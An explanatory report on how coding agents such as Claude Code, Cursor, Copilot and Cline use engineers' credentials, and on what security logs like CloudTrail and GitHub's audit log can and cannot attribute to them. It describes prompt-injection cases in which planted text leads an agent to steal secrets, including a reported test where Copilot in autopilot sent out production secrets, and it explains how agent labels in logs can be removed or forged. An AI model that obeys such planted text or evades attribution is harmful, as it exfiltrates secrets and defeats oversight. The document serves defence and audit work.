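# Coding agents that use engineers' credentials, and what company security teams can see of them

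## What coding agents do and how companies normally monitor access

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and call other systems to finish a programming task. An engineer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works through it, often in many steps, on the engineer's own computer or on a machine that the vendor runs. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cline. Earlier code-completion tools only suggested text, but an agent can delete a directory, query a database or publish a change to the company's shared code. It usually does this with inherited credentials, which are the keys, tokens and login sessions it can use because it runs under the engineer's account. Security teams track access to company systems mostly by account name, so much of what an agent does appears to them under the engineer's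 name.

Most professional developers now seem to use coding agents. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, 90% used them at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% did so daily. Claude Code led with 39%, followed by Copilot (21%), OpenAI's Codex (16%) and Cursor (12%). In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), only 59% of the 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered in late April 2026 used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. Stack Overflow's sample also included executives and students, but that does not explain the whole gap, because only 40% of the developers in it used agents daily.

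Both surveys have weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow finds respondents for its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and the April poll probably has the same bias. JetBrains weights its answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products, but it sells coding agents. Even on the lower figure, most engineers at a company with a few hundred of them probably run a coding agent.

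### The agent loop

The language model itself only produces text. A second program, the client, does everything else, and it may be a terminal tool (one the engineer runs by typing commands) or an extension to a code editor. Many sources call it the harness, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* does. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out the cycle for Claude Code, and the other tools work in essentially the same way:

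1. The engineer types a prompt into the client.
2. The client sends the prompt to the company that hosts the model, together with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. This request is a model call.
3. The model's reply contains text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for one action, such as reading a named file or running a given command.
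4. The client checks the action against its settings, asks the engineer for approval where they require it, and carries the action out.
5. The client sends the result back in a new model call. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a reply contains no tool call.

Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. The model's first reply requests a test run, and the client runs the tests and returns three failures. The second reply requests two files, the source code and its tests. The third requests an edit and another test run, which passes, and the fourth reports the fix in plain text. One sentence from the engineer leads to four model calls and five tool calls, and the engineer specified none of the tool calls. A larger job can involve dozens of tool calls.

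How much the engineer sees before step 4 depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the client prompts the engineer before editing files or running shell commands. Recent versions default to an auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of prompting the engineer. An approval can also cover more than the engineer intended. GitHub warns that if an engineer lets Copilot's terminal version delete one file and extends that approval to the rest of the session, the approval covers every later use of the delete command, including one that empties the whole directory.

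It is not clear how closely engineers supervise coding agents. In the Stack Overflow poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, says many developers run agents with automatic approval switched on, so the agents have the developers' full permissions and little oversight. OWASP gives no number, and the poll relies on self-reports. Both could be right, because an engineer who has approved whole classes of command may not think of that as autopilot.

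### Model calls and service calls

Suppose the engineer in the example adds "and push the fix to GitHub", the site where the company keeps its code. The next reply contains a request to run `git push`, and the client runs it on the laptop. Git finds the engineer's saved credential and sends the new code to GitHub, which checks the credential, accepts the code and can record a push by the engineer's account. The push is a service call, which is a request made during an agent's work to a system the engineer can use, such as a cloud account, a code host or an internal database. Git then prints a few lines of output, and the client sends them to Anthropic in the next model call.

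Anthropic has now received the instruction, the requested command and the printed outcome. The push itself went to GitHub without passing through Anthropic's servers, and GitHub received none of the conversation. The client normally uses one credential to reach Anthropic, and git uses another to reach GitHub. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code exports records of its activity, the identity attached to each event comes from the credential for model calls. Commits, the saved changes that git sends, can partly link the two sides, because Claude Code's built-in instructions can lead the model to add a line naming Claude as co-author. The engineer can turn that off, and a database query has no commit message that could include the line.

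| Event | Who can record it | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | The client, the model's host, and any vendor server or company proxy in between | The requests that the agent's commands sent to other systems |
| Tool call | The client; security software on the machine, for the programs that start | What the called service did with the request |
| Service call | The called service; network equipment on the route, though encryption usually hides the content | The prompt and the model's replies |

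The counts on the two sides can differ. In the auth.ts example, there may have been no service calls if the tests touched nothing outside the laptop. In another session, the model might write a short script that fetches 500 customer records and prints "done". The client would log one command, the model's host would receive the script and the word "done", and the database could log 500 reads.

Some tool calls go through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The MCP server calls the service itself, often with its own credentials, so the service may record the server's account instead of the engineer's.

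### Four tools and where they run

GitHub Copilot has an agent mode inside code editors, a terminal version released for general use in February 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and a cloud agent that runs on GitHub's infrastructure. GitHub offers a choice of models, including Anthropic's. Users of the terminal version can instead connect it to another provider or to a model on their own machine, and GitHub gives instructions for both. If the model runs on the user's laptop, model calls stay there and no outside company can log them.

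Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its maker also offers a terminal version and cloud agents. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its model providers, alongside Cursor's own models. Engineers can supply their own key for a provider, but according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, those requests still go through the company's servers, which assemble the final prompt. Cursor could therefore log model calls that are billed to another account. Neither Cursor nor the provider necessarily keeps a record, and for most models Cursor has agreements under which the provider stores no inputs or outputs.

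Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It began in the terminal and now also runs in editors, a desktop application and the browser. It uses Anthropic's Claude models, which companies can reach directly or through a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Data usage* covers access through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. The choice affects who can log model calls, since a company that uses its own cloud account may be able to keep records there.

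Cline is an open-source agent that engineers typically install as an editor extension. It comes without a model, so the engineer or their company connects it to a provider such as Bedrock, OpenAI or Anthropic, or to any endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Cline tells business customers that their code never leaves their environment. That can be true of Cline's own servers, but an agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere has to send that host the code it is working on. Cline also warns about personal API keys scattered across laptops. A model call made with one of these keys may be recorded in an account the engineer's company does not control.

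### Agents on the laptop and agents in the cloud

A local agent's client runs on the engineer's machine and carries out tool calls there. Anthropic says that Claude Code, when run locally, can run any command the engineer could. A cloud agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so the engineer can hand over a task and close the laptop. Cursor's *Background agents* says that each of its cloud agents has its own virtual machine and that the agent's commands never touch the engineer's environment. The agent can still reach company systems because its machine has the repository (the project's code and its history), secrets such as passwords and keys, and network access. A cloud agent can also make service calls, but the company has probably not installed its security software on the agent's machine.

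Vendors partly compensate by keeping their own records. For Claude Code's web version, Anthropic sends all outbound traffic through a proxy that logs it, and keeps the engineer's GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent runs. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that every step happens in a commit and is visible in logs, whereas decisions in an editor session are "untracked and lost to time unless committed". GitHub wrote the page to promote the cloud agent, and the comparison is more about teamwork than security, but the description of editor sessions is unusually frank for a company that sells both products.

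The distinction between local and cloud agents is blurred. GitHub explains that an engineer using Copilot in the terminal can send a task to the cloud by typing an ampersand before the prompt, and can later switch between the local and remote sessions. In *Cursor*, E2B, a company that rents out isolated machines for agents, describes a mixed set-up in which Cursor runs the agent loop in its own cloud while the tool calls execute on an E2B machine. Cursor then holds the conversation, and the services that the commands call keep the remaining records.

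### What a security team ordinarily relies on

Companies monitored access long before coding agents existed, and their monitoring starts with employee accounts. Each employee has an account, usually in a central directory, and signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a prompt on a phone. Administrators attach permissions to each account so that, for example, only some engineers can read the billing database.

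When people sign in to a system and use it, the system records who did what and when in an audit log. A typical entry holds the time, the account, the action, the object of the action and the network address of the request. The maker of the system decides which actions to record, so a security team has to ask what a vendor's audit logs contain. Cursor's *Enterprise*, for example, lists audit logs of sign-ins, user management and administrative actions in Cursor, but not of the commands that the agent runs.

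A large company has dozens of these logs. The team collects them in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central place to search them. It writes rules there that raise an alert when, for instance, one account downloads a hundred repositories in an hour or signs in from Lisbon and Singapore on the same morning. The team links records from different services mainly by account name.

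Companies monitor individual laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It can also block activity it classes as suspicious. When an agent pushes code, EDR can record that git ran and that the agent's client launched it, but it does not normally collect the prompt behind the command. Most companies also keep a list of approved software and compare it with what employees have installed, though few have a complete list of the coding agents in use.

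Most access monitoring assumes that a person took every action recorded under their account. This was never entirely true, because thieves sign in with stolen passwords and engineers leave scripts running overnight under their own accounts. Security teams address the first problem by looking for behaviour that does not fit the account's owner, and the second by giving automated jobs separate accounts. Neither measure covers a coding agent on an engineer's laptop, because the engineer started the agent and meant it to have access, and the agent has no account of its own. For example, when Copilot's terminal version opens a pull request (a proposal to change shared code), GitHub marks the engineer as the author.

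An overnight script runs the commands its author wrote, but an agent's next command depends on what the model has just read. OWASP warns that outsiders may plant instructions in that material, including in bug reports, review comments, error messages and web pages. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a bug whose report contains hidden text telling the agent to read a secret key and send it elsewhere. If the agent complies, the audit log of the system that holds the key will show a read by the engineer's account, with a valid login, from the engineer's usual laptop.

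OWASP says that the developer who accepts and commits code is responsible for it, and that companies should record who approved which change, with which tool and model version. Attribution, which means establishing which person and which agent caused a recorded action, also requires finding out whether the engineer typed the command, approved it, approved a similar one earlier, or was asleep while a cloud agent ran it.

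## How agents obtain and use an engineer's credentials

A coding agent on a laptop can use an engineer's credentials because the operating system runs it under the engineer's user account. When any program opens a file, the operating system checks the permissions of the account that the program runs under. A program started by another program normally runs under the same account and gets a copy of the first one's environment variables, which are named settings such as `AWS_PROFILE=staging`. The engineer's terminal starts the client, the client starts a shell, and the shell starts `git` or `aws`, so they all run as the engineer, whether the engineer or the model chose the command.

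Programs have always run with the access of the person who starts them. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) argues that this was reasonable when only the engineer used that access, but an agent also reads text by other people, which can influence what it does. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adds that agents start other programs that the agents' safeguards do not observe, and that they act too fast for a person to check each step. Heaton sells advice on AI tools and Ganesan is proposing a new login system, so both have a reason to stress the problem, but their account of how agents get access matches the vendors' documentation.

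### What an agent can use

Many credentials are in ordinary files. A project folder often contains a plain-text settings file called `.env`, which may include database passwords and access tokens. The engineer's home directory may hold private SSH keys for logging in to servers and code hosts, and long-lived keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers usually list `.env` in `.gitignore` so that git leaves it out of the repository. OWASP points out that this doesn't stop an agent from reading the file, because the agent reads the disk directly.

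File permissions do little to protect credentials from an agent the engineer runs. On Linux, Claude Code saves its login in a file that only the engineer's account can read. This keeps out other users of the machine, but every program the engineer starts runs under that account, so the permissions don't stop it from reading the file.

Other credentials are login sessions. An engineer who runs `aws login` signs in through the browser, and the session lasts up to 12 hours, according to Anthropic's set-up instructions. Any `aws` command the agent runs during that time can use the session. The engineer may have to confirm the sign-in on a phone, but only once, at the start. The engineer also signs in once to GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, which saves a token for later use. When it can, `gh` keeps the token in the operating system's encrypted credential store, but running `gh auth token` under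 the engineer's account prints it in plain text.

An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI, that keeps private keys unlocked in memory. Other programs can use it to sign logins without receiving the key. While the SSH agent is running, a coding agent can therefore use the key to push code or log in to a server, but it cannot copy the key.

An agent running on a laptop connected to the company's private network can also reach dashboards, databases and internal APIs that outsiders cannot, and some of these accept requests from anyone on that network. A cloud agent can have similar access. Heaton cites a warning from Tailscale, whose software links machines into private networks, that OpenAI's Codex Cloud could by default reach "nearly everything" on a customer's Tailscale network.

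A theft in late 2025 gives some idea of how many credentials a machine holds. Malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages and published the secrets it found. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analysed them. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, with nearly nine copies of each on average. The chart on the report's download page, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), shows that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 405 held over a hundred. However, 59% of the machines were shared build servers, so the figures for an ordinary laptop may be quite different.

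### One request and six calls

Suppose an engineer asks an agent on a laptop why last night's deployment failed. The agent takes six steps before it answers.

| Step | What the agent does | Credential it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the project's `.env` file | The engineer's user account on the laptop |
| 2 | Runs `aws ecs describe-services`, which reports the state of applications running on AWS | The engineer's AWS login session |
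| 3 | Downloads a configuration object from S3, AWS's file storage | The same AWS session |
| 4 | Opens an issue (a report in the project's task list) with `gh` | The GitHub token that `gh` saved when the engineer signed in |
| 5 | Queries the ticket system through an MCP server | An API key in the MCP server's configuration, for an account the team shares |
| 6 | Calls an internal deployment API | A token from the `.env` file, which the company issued to a test application |

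The agent uses five credentials, and none identifies an agent. The agent reaches a service under the engineer's own name only in steps 2, 3 and 4. The ticket system receives a request from the team's shared account, and the internal API receives one from a test application.

After step 1, the next model call sends the token and everything else in `.env` to the model's host. Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, an article about one of GitGuardian's scanners, warns that the host may then log or cache the token.

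Small changes in how the agent works can also change which credential it uses. If the `.env` file contained an AWS key and the agent loaded the file into its shell before step 2, the `aws` tool would normally use that key, because keys in environment variables take precedence over the saved login. The same command would then reach AWS under a different identity.

### Approval and sandboxing in the four tools

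All four tools can ask the engineer before they act, and all four have a mode in which they mostly do not.

| Tool | Modes with checks | Mode with few or no checks | Sign-in for model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual: the engineer approves most commands. Auto: a classifier reviews them | Bypass permissions | Claude account, API key, cloud provider or company gateway |
| Cursor | Auto-review: listed calls run, and a classifier reviews calls that are neither listed nor sandboxed | Run Everything | Cursor account, or a personal key for a model provider |
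| Copilot in the terminal | The engineer approves a command once or for the session | Autopilot | GitHub account, or another provider that the engineer connects |
| Cline | The engineer approves each action, or switches on automatic approval by type of action | YOLO mode | An account or key for the chosen provider |

Coding agents that run locally access GitHub in nearly the same way. `git` and `gh` use the logins the engineer has already saved, whichever account pays for the model. Copilot is a partial exception because its sign-in is a GitHub login, which its built-in GitHub tools can use.

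Claude Code may make model calls through a different account from the one the engineer logged in with. An engineer may have logged in with the company's subscription and also have an API key set as an environment variable. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then uses the key once the engineer has approved it, and the model calls go through the account that owns the key. If a company reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Claude Code can sign in to Bedrock with the same AWS session that steps 2 and 3 use.

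Defaults have moved towards fewer permission prompts. Claude Code's auto mode is now the default. It began as a research preview that developers had to switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Administrators can turn it off, and sessions start in Manual mode in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data.

In Manual mode, the engineer in the example would normally see up to five prompts. Step 1 causes none, because Claude Code can read files in the project folder without approval. In auto mode, the engineer might see no prompts. Reads in the project folder skip the classifier, and Anthropic's list of actions allowed by default includes "Reading .env and sending credentials to their matching API", which describes steps 1 and 6. Read-only web requests are also on the list, so steps 2 and 3 would probably pass. Step 4 is harder to predict, because the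 classifier is meant to block actions that go beyond the request, and the agent changed a shared system when the engineer had asked a question.

These rules are sensible for a tool that debugs software, since the agent has to use a development token to test code that needs one. The classifier also blocks many actions by default, including production deployments, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and printing a live credential into the session transcript. When Claude Code sends the classifier's requests itself, it leaves out the results of tool calls, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. However, this means the classifier has to evaluate a command without the content the agent has just read. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

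Autopilot modes depend much more on the model. Heaton describes a test in which the security firm Adversa AI had the terminal version of Copilot, running in autopilot, read a web page containing scrambled instructions. The agent unscrambled and followed them. Within 28 seconds, it had sent the contents of a file of production secrets to the researchers' server, and nothing on the engineer's screen showed this. One model did this in half of the attempts, and two others refused. When model selection is automatic, the engineer does not choose which one runs. GitHub declined to treat the result as a vulnerability because the user had pointed the agent at untrusted content.

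Unlike approval, a sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces while a command runs, regardless of how the command is written. Claude Code has one for macOS, Linux and Windows' built-in Linux environment, but it is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, the tools that read and edit files, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has changed that setting.

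Commands can use most credentials even inside the sandbox. The sandbox's default settings restrict where commands can write and which internet addresses they can contact, but they restrict reading much less. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a guide on a training company's site, says that by default commands can read SSH keys and the AWS credentials file, and that they inherit the access tokens in the engineer's environment variables. If the engineer switched on the sandbox and allowed the necessary addresses, the agent in the example could probably still take all six steps.

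A company can restrict access to credentials further. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, recommends starting with a Claude Code setting that blocks access to named credential files and removes named environment variables before each sandboxed command. That protects the AWS login from a malicious package script. But `aws ecs describe-services` needs the same login, so step 2 would fail unless the company gave the agent another way to access AWS.

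Rules that stop an agent's file tools from reading a secret file may not stop its shell commands from doing so. The University of Vermont's guide for Claude Code users separates rules for the built-in file tools from sandbox rules for shell commands, and a company that wants to keep the agent out of `.env` needs both. In Cursor, engineers can list secret files in `.cursorignore` so that the agent's file reader skips them, but Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* says that the list cannot restrict terminal commands or MCP tools. The same page calls `.cursorignore`, Auto-review and lists of permitted commands "best-effort guardrails", and tells companies to combine them with approvals, hooks and sandboxing.

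### Cloud agents

A cloud agent starts on a fresh machine without the engineer's login sessions, so someone has to supply its credentials. Vendors and customers can therefore give the agent an identity separate from the engineer's, and they have done so to different degrees.

GitHub did the most to give its agent a separate identity. When it launched Copilot's cloud agent in 2025, commits listed Copilot as the author and the engineer who had assigned the task as co-author, and the agent could push only to its own branches. A reader of the project's history could therefore tell the agent's work from the engineer's. This identity applies only on GitHub, so if a team also gives the agent a database password or an AWS key, those systems attribute its actions to whichever account owns the credential.

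Each Cursor cloud agent runs in a virtual machine that can present a short-lived signed token to AWS, Google Cloud or Azure and receive temporary access in return. The agent would then appear in AWS under a role that the company had created for cloud agents, rather than under an engineer's login. The company has to set this up, and a team that doesn't may store a long-lived key instead. Cursor also checks each user's access to a repository before a cloud agent can work on it, and administrators can add a further restriction for the whole organisation.

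In Claude Code's hosted sessions, the virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. An Anthropic proxy adds the engineer's GitHub credential to requests after they leave the machine, which makes that credential harder to steal. The proxy also refuses to delete branches. However, Anthropic says GitHub applies its branch rules to the access the engineer connected, so a session can push changes despite any rule that access can bypass.

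In the cloud, the six-call example would probably stop at step 1, because a file that git ignores is not in the repository. The agent could continue only if the team had uploaded the secrets separately, arranged AWS access, and connected the virtual machine to the internal network.

### How MCP servers hold credentials

Step 5 in the example uses a credential that the engineer may have forgotten. An MCP server can be a small program that the client starts on the laptop, and it needs a credential for whatever system it connects to. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes the usual arrangement, in which the engineer puts an API key in a configuration file and the client passes it to the server at start-up as an environment variable or as part of the command. Trail of Bits found this pattern in the official MCP servers for Google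 Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

The model can search tickets without seeing the key, because the MCP server adds the key to the request that goes to the ticket system. But an agent that can run shell commands can usually read the key from the configuration file, because that file is typically as readable as the `.env` file.

OAuth is the main alternative. The user approves access in a browser, and the service issues a token that can expire and limit access. The client still has to store the token, and SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that on Linux and Windows, Claude Code keeps it in a file in the user's home directory. SecretSpec makes a competing way to store secrets, but Anthropic's documentation gives the same file locations for Claude Code's own login.

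Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* shows that the number of MCP servers in one public directory rose from 714 in January 2025 to 16,098 in July. The most widely repeated figures on MCP servers' credentials appear in Ganesan's November 2026 paper. Of 5,205 open-source servers, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys (which keep working until someone replaces them) or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth.

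Ganesan cites an announcement by Astrix, a company that sells tools for managing the credentials of software and agents. The research behind the announcement is a year older than Ganesan's paper. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, explains that Astrix searched GitHub for MCP servers, found 5,205 repositories and downloaded each one's README, the page that introduces a project to its users. Astrix then used a language model to read these files and sort the servers by type of credential. It did not check the code or how companies had set up the servers.

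The figures are weaker than they look in the paper. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably describe some 3,700 servers rather than 5,205. The language model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown", meaning that the README mentioned credentials but the model could not identify which kind. The 88% appears to include these servers, since 53, 8.5 and 26.4 add up to 87.9. Skverer concedes that the model was probably wrong about whether some servers need credentials at all.

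Among servers whose credential type the model could identify, static keys and tokens outnumbered OAuth by about six to one. Static credentials would have a 79% share if every server whose type it could not identify used them, and would still be in the majority if all of those servers used OAuth. The sample leans towards popular projects, and it dates from October 2025, so it does not reflect any growth in OAuth use since then.

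Skverer also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables. This is less serious than it sounds, because the free tool that Astrix released with the research also passes the key to the MCP server in an environment variable, but fetches it from an encrypted vault, where the key stays between sessions.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, were valid. Of the valid secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which typically contain a database's address, a user name and a password. Popular set-up guides seem to be part of the cause, since they often recommend putting the key directly into the file.

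These numbers cover only published files, not configuration files that stay on laptops or in companies' private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret of some kind in 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Companies' own MCP files therefore likely contain many more than 24,008 secrets, though nobody has counted.

### What an approval does and does not limit

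If Claude Code is in Manual mode at step 4, the client shows the engineer the `gh issue create` command and waits for approval. Approving it lets that command run but doesn't change the token's scope. The standard `gh` login grants broad control over every private repository the engineer can use, so the token that opened an issue can also push code to another project. Similarly, the agent downloads one object at step 3, but the AWS session may permit the engineer to read thousands.

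An approval also covers whatever the command does once it starts. Anthropic warns that a shell command the engineer approves can write anywhere the engineer's account can, even though Manual mode asks before Claude Code's file tools go outside the project folder. The engineer may learn very little about these effects from the command shown on the screen. For example, `npm install` can run scripts from each package it installs, without a separate prompt for each one. `npm test` runs whatever is in the test files, which the agent may have just edited.

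A standing approval for every `aws` command would cover deletions as well as status checks. Rules that forbid commands are not much more precise. A rule against `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests, matches only the command as written, so an agent could send the same request with a few lines of Python.

Prompts still let an engineer who reads them stop a strange command before it runs, and Manual mode prompts for any command that no rule covers. But Ganesan counts such safeguards among the recurring weaknesses in incidents involving agents' and developers' credentials, because they run inside the program they are supposed to constrain, and text that misleads the agent may also get past them.

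Limiting the credential itself is more dependable. OWASP recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, and Heaton advises companies to keep production secrets off engineers' machines and to give agents separate tokens where a tool supports them. Delegated tokens go further by naming both the engineer and the agent. Most companies could start with the simpler step of narrowing a credential's permissions. If the AWS session in the example could read only the failed service's status and configuration file, the agent could do nothing else with it, whatever the engineer approved.

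## What existing logs record of an agent's calls

Suppose a security analyst wants to find out what the agent did when it investigated a failed deployment the day before. The analyst can search the company's usual logs but has no copy of the agent's session.

Step 1 is the hardest to find. The client read the `.env` file from the laptop's disk without contacting an outside service, so no audit log has an entry for it. Operating systems can log file reads, but few companies turn this on for every file because programs normally open thousands of them. The client sent the file's contents off the laptop in its next model call, but over an encrypted connection.

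### The two AWS calls

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, sorts calls into types, and the type determines whether a call is recorded. Calls that manage resources, such as creating an application or checking its status, are management events, which CloudTrail logs by default. Step 2, `aws ecs describe-services`, is one of these, because AWS says that ECS, its service for running applications, logs all such operations as management events. CloudTrail keeps them for 90 days in a searchable list called Event history. To keep them longer, a company has to set up its own store.

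AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the fields in each log entry. The fields most useful for step 2 would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Content for step 2 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `userIdentity` | The engineer's AWS identity and the time the login session began | Whether the engineer or the agent ran the command |
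| `accessKeyId`, inside `userIdentity` | The ID of the temporary key that signed the request | Which of the programs using that key sent it |
| `sourceIPAddress` | The public address of the laptop, office or company network | Which machine sent it, if several share the address |
| `userAgent` | The name and version of the `aws` tool | Which program started the tool |
| `requestID` | An ID that ECS generates for the call | Which prompt or agent session led to it |

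According to AWS, the identity fields can show whether a request came from a user, a role, a federated login or another AWS service. A coding agent on a laptop has no category of its own, because it uses the engineer's session. The entry may also include `mfaAuthenticated`, which indicates whether the login used a second proof of identity. This field can mislead an analyst, because "true" on a call made at 3 p.m. may refer to a prompt the engineer confirmed on a phone at 9 a.m.

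The access key ID identifies the credential used. If the agent had loaded an AWS key from the `.env` file before step 2, the entry would contain a different key ID and probably a different identity. The analyst could then see that the call did not use the engineer's normal login, but not why.

CloudTrail also records the parameters of a request, so the analyst could see which services the agent asked about. For calls that only read data, it leaves the response field empty, so the analyst could not see what the agent got back. AWS warns that entries in the log files are in no particular order, so the analyst has to sort them by time to reconstruct the sequence of calls.

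Step 3 probably left no record in CloudTrail. Downloading an object from S3 is a data event, AWS's term for an operation on or inside a resource. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail does not log data events by default and that logging them costs extra. Data events are often numerous, so a company may reasonably decide not to pay to record every file its applications read. It can pay less by logging only certain operations or certain storage buckets, such as the one that holds production configuration.

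AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* explains that Event history never shows data events, even when they are switched on, so the analyst would have to query the stored logs to find the download. An analyst who searched only Event history would see the status check from step 2 but nothing for step 3, and might conclude that the agent had downloaded nothing. The stored entry would name the bucket and the object but not include the contents, so the analyst could not tell from it whether the configuration file held a password.

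AWS's term "ECS Agent" can also mislead. In October 2025, AWS announced data events for ECS Agent activity (AWS, 2025). This agent is a program that connects a server to ECS and requests tasks from it, and it has nothing to do with AI. A company that switched on these events to monitor coding agents would pay more and learn nothing new about step 2.

### Why the user-agent string is weak evidence

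The `userAgent` field identifies the software that sent a request, and the term is much older than AI agents. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes a sample entry whose string begins with `aws-cli/2.13.5`, lists versions of Python and Linux, and ends with `command/cloudtrail.start-logging`. The string identifies the tool and the command, but not the program that started the tool. Step 2 would produce a similar string whether the engineer typed the command or Claude Code ran it. If the agent used a Python script instead, the string would normally name AWS's Python library.

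The caller can also change the user-agent string. botocore's *useragent.py*, part of the library behind AWS's Python tools, lists four settings that change it, including an application ID of up to 50 characters. AWS's *Application ID* says customers can use this ID to identify which of their applications made a call. AWS does not check or interpret the value. A company could set the environment variable `AWS_SDK_UA_APP_ID` to "claude-code" in the agent's shell and search CloudTrail for that label. But the agent could remove or replace the label, and some older AWS libraries ignore the setting. A program that builds its own requests can send any user-agent string, because AWS identifies the caller by the request's signature.

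A label that identifies an agent's calls can easily get lost. For example, Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, adds `AmazonQ-For-IDE` to the user-agent string when it runs an AWS command from a code editor. A user, ymhiroki, reported in *AWS_EXECUTION_ENV not propagated when executing shell scripts containing AWS CLI commands* that the label disappeared when the command was inside a shell script. Amazon Q added the label only if the command it was about to run contained the text "aws ", which `bash ./test.sh` does not. Agents write and run scripts all the time, so this would not be rare.

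Recent versions of the `aws` tool also put a session ID in the string. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, confirmed in a test that the ID appears in CloudTrail (*Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable*, 2026). The tool calculates the ID from a machine ID, the terminal's name and a timestamp, and creates a new one after 30 minutes without a command. Commands that an agent runs outside the engineer's terminal may therefore get a different ID from those the engineer types, which could help an analyst separate the two groups of calls. The ID would not show which group came from the agent, because an ordinary background script might also get its own ID. Since July 2026, users have been able to switch the ID off with an environment variable.

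A label in the user-agent string can help a company find agents that identify themselves. A missing label is very weak evidence that no agent made the call, and anyone who controls the command can forge the label.

### The GitHub call

In step 4, `gh issue create` sends GitHub the token that `gh` saved when the engineer signed in. GitHub looks up the token's owner and publishes the issue under the engineer's name. Colleagues will probably think the engineer wrote it, unless the agent identifies itself in the text.

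GitHub's audit log would also name the engineer as the actor if the agent opened a pull request with this token, because the token belongs to the engineer. GitHub says the log covers agent activity on its website, but not session data from programs on users' machines, such as prompts sent to Copilot locally. Copilot's terminal version therefore has much the same gap as Claude Code, even though GitHub makes both the tool and the audit log.

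GitHub may still receive a hint that an agent ran `gh`. The release notes for version 2.89.0 of `gh` list a change that records "agentic invocations" in the user-agent string. Code in a separate copy of the tool describes the hint as a suffix, `Agent/` followed by a name, and fixes the `gh api` command, which had been leaving it out. Version 2.91.0 began to collect usage data by default, and Masiero's *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection* reports that one field is called `agent`. But this data goes to GitHub's internal analysis systems, so GitHub might know that an agent opened the issue while the engineer's company does not.

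Tools of this kind can detect agents by checking environment variables that the client sets. For example, *CodingAgentDetector.cs*, part of Microsoft's Aspire command-line tool, reports Claude when it finds a variable such as `CLAUDECODE`. This works as long as nobody changes the variable and the agent uses the tool that checks it. An agent can also print the engineer's token with `gh auth token` and pass it to another program, which would not add the suffix. Microsoft's notes on `gh` for an agent called Entrabot recommend getting a token this way, so an agent that does this may not be trying to hide.

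Audit records are much better for agents that run on GitHub's servers, because GitHub starts the session and knows who asked for it. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, when Copilot's cloud agent opens a pull request, `actor_is_agent` is true, `agent_session_id` identifies the session and `user` names the person who initiated the event. Administrators can find these events by searching for `actor:Copilot`. For actions on GitHub, at least, the events show both that an agent acted and who initiated the action. The prompts and replies are in the session's own records, some of which GitHub can now stream to customers.

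This depends on GitHub knowing about the session, which running an agent in a data centre does not ensure. Claude Code's hosted sessions use the engineer's GitHub credential, so GitHub would probably attribute their actions to the engineer, as it does for an agent on the engineer's laptop.

### What GitHub's documentation leaves unclear

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined which records coding agents leave at each stage of software development. They collected 121 items of documentation and contract terms covering Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. They published the preprint in August 2026 and revised it heavily in September.

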